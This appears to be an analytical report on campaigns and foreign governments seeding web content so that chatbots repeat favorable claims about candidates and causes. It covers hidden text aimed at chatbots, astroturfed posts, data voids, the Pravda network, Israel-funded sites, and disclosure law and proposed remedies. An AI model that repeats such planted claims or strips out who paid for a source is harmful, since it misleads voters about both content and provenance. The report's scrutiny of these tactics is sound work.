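| Practice | Is it true? | Does the reader learn who wrote it? | Would the reader object? |
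|---|---|---|---|
| Issue page on the candidate's website | Usually easy to check | Yes | Unlikely |
| Ballotpedia entry | Usually easy to check | Yes, for a candidate's survey answers | Unlikely |
| Opposition research written for chatbots | Often true but one-sided | Yes, if the group signs it | Perhaps, if the chatbot leaves out the group's name |
| Hundreds of near-identical pages | Varies | Depends on the websites | Probably, because repetition looks like agreement |
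| Undisclosed paid placements | Varies | No | Yes |
| Reddit posts by supposed ordinary users | The facts may be true, but the identity is false | No | Yes |
| Text hidden from human readers | Hard for readers to check | No | Yes |

An issue page can pass all three tests and still mislead by leaving something out. If Kellan's page listed the new apartments but omitted that her plan does nothing about existing rents, it could mislead a renter even if every sentence were true. Campaigns have always left things out too, and this is mainly a reason to want the chatbot's answer to include Purvis's page as well.

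Opposition research is harder to judge. Kelsie Taggart of American Bridge told NOTUS that her group was trying to "get the correct information" to voters through its files on Republicans. Voters can benefit from accurate information that a candidate would rather hide, but they should also know that the files are meant to hurt one party's candidates. Two ChatGPT answers about Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for Senate in North Carolina, show how easily a chatbot can obscure the source of a criticism. Asked about his record on crime, it said that "critics portray him as soft-on-crime" and also gave his supporters' view. Asked whether moderate Republicans should support him, it called him "a poor fit" without attributing the judgment to anyone. NOTUS doesn't trace either answer to campaign material, and a voter would have had no way to do so.

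Near-identical pages can deceive by their number alone, even if what they say is true. Suppose a chatbot cites three websites that say Kellan's plan will lower rents, and one consultant wrote all three. The resident sees three sources agreeing when there is only one. Publishing many pages on different subjects would be much easier to defend. Visigent's plan for Mike Minogue included hundreds of pages, but Reuters did not report that they would repeat one another.

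Reuters also did not report whether Visigent's paid placements would be labeled. Readers know to treat a clearly labeled placement as an advertisement. If a seller believes a label would ruin the placement's value, the client is paying to make it look independent.

The same distinction applies to Reddit. CampSight advised Dustin Lloyd to post there. A candidate who posts under his own name is just campaigning, but a staff member who poses as a renter deceives readers even if every fact in the post is right, because they give weight to a neighbor who seems to have nothing to gain.

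Some parts of a web page that visitors can't see are legitimate, such as structured data and the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people, because they describe what everyone else can see. Hidden text becomes deceptive when it gives a chatbot claims or instructions that the visible page doesn't contain, because its author has kept the people it affects from examining it.

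### Data voids and local races

Deception works best in a data void, where a chatbot can find little other information on a subject. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit of chatbots, a chatbot normally repeats a false claim from such a void only when the user asks a very specific question, good sources have barely covered the subject, and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

Local races often meet the first two conditions. Suppose an anonymous web page appears in October saying that Kellan owns land on Mill Street, where she wants to allow apartments. A resident asks a chatbot, "Does Ruth Kellan own land on Mill Street?" The page matches the question almost word for word. The town's one newspaper has never written about the claim, and no national fact-checker follows the race. A careful chatbot would reply that it found only one anonymous source, while a less careful one might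 say yes. If the rumor were about a Senate candidate, a chatbot would soon also find a denial and several news stories.

A false story can also create its own void. Russian state media claimed that a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. According to Sadeghi, the name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so the invented story had almost no competition, and several chatbots repeated it.

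Honest work is also more valuable in small races because it has little competition from other pages. Kellan could publish a list of the property she owns before anyone asked, and a chatbot would probably find it. But she can't prepare a page for every possible rumor, and whoever starts a rumor chooses its subject.

### What foreign efforts have achieved

Foreign governments have tried to influence chatbots on a much larger scale than any known US campaign. The biggest effort is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report that the AI Incident Database excerpts. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time.

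The *LLMs grooming or data voids?* audit found much less. In April 2025, it tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, using 13 prompts several times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites. Most of the answers with links warned that the claims were unverified or disputed. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories.

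The researchers criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims, so it benefits from alarm about them. The researchers' own audit is also limited because it used few prompts and collected everything on one day. But both the researchers and NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse on obscure subjects than on well-covered ones, and millions of articles seem to have achieved little where good information already existed.

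A July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard supports this. They asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and were less likely than ordinary search engines to leave a false story completely unchallenged. AI search summaries did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. This is a concern for elections because more voters see these summaries than ask a chatbot. Google, whose summaries did better than Bing's, objected that people rarely ask such questions.

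The result may be too reassuring for a place like Harlow Bend. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories, and many concerned major events. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data can greatly improve models' answers. Nobody is likely to write such an article about Kellan's land before the election, and even if someone did, no new model would be trained on it in time.

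### Israel's contract for chatbot answers

Israel's campaign is closer to the service that US consultants sell. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as a foreign agent in September 2025 with a $6 million contract, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The firm agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the contract as quoted by Responsible Statecraft. Clock Tower X (2026) confirmed in a June 2026 filing with the Justice Department that it was working for the media company Havas on a campaign for the State of Israel, and said the purpose was to combat antisemitism.

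Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million. That figure appears to combine the $15 million Havas had paid the firm by March 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), with the $4.5 million a month listed in the June filing for April to October. The filing labels the monthly sums "Digital Advertising", so much of the money may have been unrelated to chatbots.

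The evidence that it worked is thin. According to Axios's *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team said popular AI systems were using its websites, but the team would not share data. When Axios asked ChatGPT a question using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. In July, though, Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites, Allyvia.org, as its top source. The site may have influenced that answer, but we can't tell from one reply what Perplexity would have said without it.

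Parscale defended the work to the Examiner, saying that getting accurate information into AI systems is "ethical and critical" and that his firm discloses its role. Each website carries a statement that Clock Tower X distributes the material on Israel's behalf. But when Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from another of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. So a label on a page doesn't guarantee that a voter will learn who wrote it. A campaign can make that more likely by putting its name in the text itself, as Kellan's rewritten housing page does.

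A second firm, Piro, went further by creating the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which has no named staff or address and apparently does not legally exist. The Guardian counted 124 reports on its website, totaling more than 560,000 words, over nine days in August 2026. All but one of the headlines opened with the kind of question people ask chatbots. The reports cited sources such as the United Nations and Amnesty International, and every page had a disclosure at the bottom. Piro's cofounder says the firm was hired to publish "accurate, sourced facts".

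If that is true of each fact, the institute would pass the first test and technically pass the second, but a reader who took it for an independent think tank would surely object. The selection of facts was also lopsided. One study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages appeared 454 times across 88 reports, including some about land registration. The institute is the best example of why the third test is necessary.

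By the time The Guardian tested ChatGPT, it was warning users of a controversy over who funded the institute and linking to reporting about it. The warning depended on journalists and researchers noticing the site first, and they might never notice a similar site for, say, a hypothetical "Harlow Bend Housing Institute."

### Does competition correct errors or reward money?

Defenders of GEO can argue that rivals will keep one another honest. Purvis, for example, has a strong reason to find false claims about himself and knows enough to refute them. The work can also be cheap. Lloyd told NOTUS that CampSight was "very affordable for a grassroots candidate", and writing a clear page takes little besides time. If both candidates do the work, any advantage may be brief.

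Money has also bought less influence over chatbots than one might expect. Tom Steyer spent $200 million, yet chatbots ranked him sixth on affordability. Israel's budget was far larger than a typical campaign's, yet two news organizations couldn't get chatbots to cite the websites it paid for. Neither case is a clean test, since Steyer spent mostly on reaching voters directly, but both are evidence against the idea that a rich client can simply buy favorable answers.

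One worry is that competition to influence chatbots works only when both sides take part. Lloyd's changes in Missouri may have led a chatbot to recommend him instead of Tanya Lakins, though nothing about her record had changed. Experts told The New York Times that well-financed candidates may eventually publish a much wider range of material designed for chatbots to repeat. These candidates can also pay for placements and for staff to monitor the answers, while a poorer rival may not know that there is anything to correct.

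The effect of money probably depends on the size of the race. In a contest for governor or the Senate, both sides can afford the work and reporters supply plenty of other material, so extra spending should add little. In Harlow Bend, a volunteer could do most of a consultant's work in a weekend, and the advantage may go to whichever candidate makes the effort. Money could matter most in mid-sized races, such as a crowded congressional primary where one candidate can pay for dozens of articles, the others can't, and few reporters are checking any of them. No study has compared chatbots' answers with campaign budgets across races of different sizes, so this is a guess.

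## What rules apply, and what are AI companies doing?

Election law can require a campaign to say who paid for a web page, but no US law appears to cover how a chatbot describes a candidate after reading that page. Websites' and AI companies' own rules fill part of this gap, but few tests show how well they work.

Visigent's proposal for Mike Minogue is a useful test of the law because it combined issue pages, paid placements, YouTube videos, Reddit posts and a consultant's fee. Massachusetts rules applied because Minogue was running for governor. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaigns for Congress and the presidency, would have treated the same plan differently.

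### One plan under two sets of rules

| Part of the plan | Candidate for Congress | Candidate for governor of Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Issue pages on the campaign's own site | Must say who paid | Need no such statement |
| Paid article on a company's website | Must say who paid | Must carry a name, an address and the word "Advertisement" if the site counts as a newspaper or periodical |
| Video by a paid creator | Needs no disclaimer | Needs no "paid for by" statement |
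| Reddit posts | Need a disclaimer only if the campaign pays Reddit to run or promote them | Need no "paid for by" statement |
| Consultant's fee | Campaign reports the consultant but not the websites the consultant pays | Campaign reports both |

Federal rules are stricter about a campaign's own pages. According to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, every public website of a political committee must carry a "clear and conspicuous" disclaimer, so a House candidate's committee can't legally run an anonymous site called, say, "Housing Facts". Massachusetts's campaign finance office, OCPF, only recommends that candidates say who paid. Outside groups there must list their top donors on many internet ads, but not on their own websites or in social media posts, where a group would publish material for chatbots.

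An article that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website needs a federal disclaimer. Readers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking anything, according to the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022). The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 39* requires the word "Advertisement" on a separate line when a paid political item appears among a newspaper's or periodical's articles. Its *Section 38* bans paying an editor or publisher to support a candidate editorially. A local newspaper's website presumably counts as a newspaper under these laws, but a product-review site that chatbots cite may not.

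GEO falls outside the federal rule. A campaign promotes a message "for a fee" when it pays a website, application or advertising platform to make the message more prominent there, according to the FEC's *Commission updates regulations to address technological advances* (2024). A campaign that pays Visigent to rewrite pages until ChatGPT cites them does not pay OpenAI. If OpenAI sold a campaign a place in ChatGPT's answers, that would probably need a disclaimer. The FEC has counted paid search results as advertising since 2006, according to its *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022).

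Paid creators are exempt from the FEC's disclaimer rule. The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) quotes the FEC's explanation that the rule does not apply "where an individual is paid to create or share political content". In 2022, for example, John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent, and the video didn't mention the payment. The exemption dates from 2006, when the FEC decided that bloggers need not disclose payments because campaigns would report them. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter disclosure, says campaigns usually pay an agency, so the creator's name never appears in those reports.

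Consultants might also be able to use this exemption for written articles. The exemption covers a person who is paid to post to their own audience, which could include someone with a one-person blog as well as someone with a TikTok account. If so, an article would need a disclaimer on a company's website but not on a popular blogger's, and a chatbot could cite either one.

Reddit posts are even easier to leave unlabeled. The federal disclaimer rules wouldn't stop a House candidate's staff from posing as renters on Reddit, because the staff wouldn't be paying to place the posts. A Reddit user paid by the campaign is probably exempt as a creator.

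### Following the money

Federal campaigns must report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in an election cycle, along with the date, amount and purpose, according to the FEC's *Interpretive rule on reporting ultimate payees of political committee disbursements* (2013). The FEC's *Purposes of disbursement* shows that the purpose has to be fairly specific, rejecting descriptions such as "Outreach" and "Outside Services" as too vague.

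But the reports usually list only the first company a campaign pays. CREW's *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes* attributes this to a 1983 FEC opinion that lets campaigns leave out what a vendor pays others. In the 2020 election cycle, more than 570 campaigns sent over half of their spending to a single vendor. The largest vendor, American Made Media Consultants, handled more than $759 million for Donald Trump's campaign and its joint fundraising committee, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. If a Senate campaign paid Visigent $50,000 and Visigent passed $40,000 of it to websites and influencers, the public might see only the $50,000 payment.

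Massachusetts closes much of this gap. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 18D*, a consultant who receives $5,000 or more in a year must tell the campaign within five days about each payment to someone else. The campaign must then publicly name everyone who got more than $500 from the consultant that year. Visigent's cheapest political consulting would reach the $5,000 threshold in its first month. If Minogue bought the plan, his committee's reports should name Visigent and the websites it paid. The reports wouldn't show what the articles said, but a reporter could use them to work out where to look.

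On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties can spend in coordination with federal candidates, so a party can now pay for more of a campaign's work to shape chatbot answers. The FEC hasn't updated its guidance because it has too few members to act.

That shortage also meant that nobody could fully enforce the federal rules during the midterms. The FEC needs four members to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, and it has had too few since April 2025. In October, CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that it was down to two. Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) reports that by 7 December more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, roughly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two more members that evening.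 Until the FEC has four, a campaign can't get an official opinion on how the rules apply to chatbots.

### What happens to a disclaimer when a chatbot summarizes the page

The FEC's disclaimer rules apply to the campaign's page, but a chatbot that retrieves the page will often repeat its claims without the line at the bottom that says who paid. Search tools that keep only the relevant passages may remove that line before the model writes its answer, because a "Paid for by" notice is irrelevant to a renter's question about rents.

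How much this matters depends on where the page is. If a chatbot cites Kellan's own website, a voter can probably tell from the address who wrote it. If it cites a paid article in the Harlow Bend newspaper, the voter sees the newspaper's name but not the label that shows the newspaper's readers the article is paid, so the claim looks more independent than it is.

Nobody appears to have tested whether chatbots pass on US campaign disclaimers. The closest evidence is Drop Site News's test of one of Clock Tower X's websites, in which only some of the chatbots mentioned the Israeli connection. That test used one question about one site, so it can't show how often chatbots pass on disclosures.

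The FEC allows an ad that is too small for a full disclaimer to name the payer briefly and give the rest within one click. A chatbot could similarly put "campaign website" or "paid article" beside a citation. But the FEC wrote that option for advertisers, and it doesn't require AI companies to add such labels.

### Deepfake laws and the First Amendment

By one 2026 count, 29 states ban political deepfakes (AI-generated images, videos or recordings) or require campaigns to disclose them. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* points out that these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates. A chatbot's written answer about Kellan doesn't imitate her face or voice, and people may have written the pages it draws on without AI.

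KSL gives an example of an error that the laws don't cover, though it could have changed a vote as easily as a fake video could. In 2024 the political consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for, and it recommended a candidate based on a Trump endorsement that never happened.

The First Amendment makes such answers hard to outlaw. Governments can usually require campaigns to say who paid, since the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers in *Citizens United* (2010) even as it struck down limits on corporate political spending. Punishing falsehoods is much harder. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court declined to make a general exception to free speech for false statements, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A candidate can sue for defamation, but a public figure has to show that the speaker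 knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that is awkward to apply to a language model.

A law telling AI companies how to describe candidates would probably fail, and for good reason, because it would let officeholders influence descriptions of their opponents. A law requiring chatbots to show who paid for a source would have a better chance, though AI companies could argue that it forces them to speak.

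Several proposals from 2026 address paid content, but none appears to cover how chatbots describe candidates. The June text of the PAID Act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require disclosure of some paid political content. It exempts a committee's own website and posts by paid staff on their own accounts, unless posting is their main job. In July, Senator Adam Schiff introduced another disclosure bill, which had not received a vote by early August, according to Fortune (2026). California already requires paid creators to disclose, but its regulator has to seek a court order, which can take months. A bill there would allow fines of up to $5,000 per violation. In Massachusetts, bill S.2935 would tighten oversight of political committees, and MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists it under rules for AI advertising.

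### Rules on Google, Wikipedia and Reddit

Private rules cover some practices that election law doesn't. Google's spam policies ban producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. They also ban "site reputation abuse", publishing outside material on a website mainly to exploit the site's standing in search. Visigent's plan to buy placements on sites with high domain authority sounds a lot like the second practice. The hundreds of issue pages would be easier to defend if each told readers something useful.

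Google can lower a page's rank or remove it from search, which would also keep it out of AI Overviews. But ChatGPT might still find the page, because its search results overlap little with Google's.

Wikipedia's terms require paid editors to disclose their employer and client, and its guidelines encourage them to suggest changes on an article's discussion page instead of editing it themselves. A campaign can follow these rules and still get a wrong date fixed. Reddit bans spam and vote manipulation but lets people post under made-up names, so moderators would struggle to tell a real Harlow Bend renter from a member of Kellan's staff. Both sites' rules depend on someone noticing violations, which may not happen before the vote in a small town's election.

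### What AI companies do about manipulation

AI companies' usage policies mostly restrict what people do with a chatbot, but generative engine optimization (GEO) works through the web pages the chatbot reads. OpenAI's October 2025 policies ban using its products for political campaigning or election interference. A consultant who had ChatGPT write 300 pages for a candidate might break the rules, but one who hired students to write the same pages would not. Policies against influence operations have the same limit, because an AI company can't take down someone else's website, even if it closes their account.

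Campaigns also have little chance to buy ads in chatbots. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they wouldn't influence answers or appear near political topics, and Anthropic said the next month that Claude would carry no ads. These limits are sensible, but they may make GEO more attractive to campaigns.

Officials at AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation, including by political actors, but gave no figures. Evertune thinks some chatbots rely more on established news outlets for election questions, but this doesn't help much where there is little news coverage. NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign propaganda was fairly encouraging, but it used only stories that fact-checkers had already covered. OpenAI seems able to act quickly against a particular source, judging by the drop in ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief after The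 Washington Post raised the issue, but few local candidates could count on a national newspaper to do that for them.

### Links to official election sites

States United provides the best test of a simpler safeguard, sending voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT scored low overall, but its scores differed greatly between questions.

| Share of answers that mention the state's election website | Nearest polling place | Other questions |
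|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88% | 34% |
| Google AI, written summaries | 100% | 50% |

States United explains that the systems can't match a voter's address to a precinct, so they have few options when asked about a polling place. They did worst on questions about who was running, the subject that matters most to campaigns. In nearly every part of the test, answers to those questions never linked directly to the state's election site, even though the state's filing records are the best evidence of who is on the ballot.

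Google's score fell to zero after it switched to lists of links in February, but that drop exaggerates the change. States United counted mentions in explanatory text, which the new lists didn't have. The lists it collected without a signed-in account still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. The total number of links per answer rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Voters had more official pages to click on but no advice about which to trust.

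States United also asked Google AI why the format had changed. The reasons in the reply included making AI search more profitable, which States United treats as an acknowledgment of Google's motives. That is weak evidence, because a language model is not a reliable source on why managers made a decision.

Factual errors in the answers fell from 7–8% in the study's first round, in fall 2025, to none in the second, in January and February 2026. But the second round covered only three states, and de la Fuente and colleagues still found errors in June. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong the day before the election.

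Anthropic instead shows a banner outside the answer when someone asks Claude about an election. The banner points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, and works even if the model's answer is wrong. States United gives no figures on how many people click it.

### Proposed remedies

States United wants every AI company to link to the relevant state election site in every election answer. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar recommendation in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. Such links would cost little and would help voters register or find a polling place. But election offices don't usually compare candidates' policies, so a link wouldn't correct a misleading description of Kellan's housing plan.

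A curated database could do more. Yamil Velez of Columbia told The New York Times that election tools should ideally use verified information about candidates instead of drawing on the whole internet. Stanford's experiment with a guide based on Ballotpedia suggests that this can work. But someone would have to decide what counts as verified, and campaigns would then try to influence that person. The database would also need to include candidates like Dale Purvis, who entered a small-town race in August. States United's narrower idea of connecting chatbots directly to official filing records would at least give them his name.

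Public logs would make chatbots' answers easier to check. A company could publish its chatbot's replies to a fixed set of election questions every day, so Purvis could see a false claim about himself without paying for CampSight. The main objection is that a log from blank chats wouldn't show what voters see after explaining their politics. Consultants could also use the log to test their pages, although they can already do this with paid tools. A law requiring such logs could also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish details of the political ads they ran.

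Researchers with access to real conversations could measure what the logs don't show, including how often chatbots recommend a candidate and which sources they use to do so. But sharing those conversations could compromise users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about their politics and upload their ballots. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who researched his ballot with Claude, said he would never tell AI how he voted. Companies could release totals instead, as Anthropic did with its count of election conversations, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of what to count.

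Labels on sources would help with paid articles only when the original page discloses the payment. For that reason, the Massachusetts rule on consultants' payments may be the most practical model for federal law. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is fair, and a reporter could compare the names in a campaign's filings with the websites that chatbots cite. But it means more paperwork for campaigns, and the records would help voters only if someone checked them before election day.
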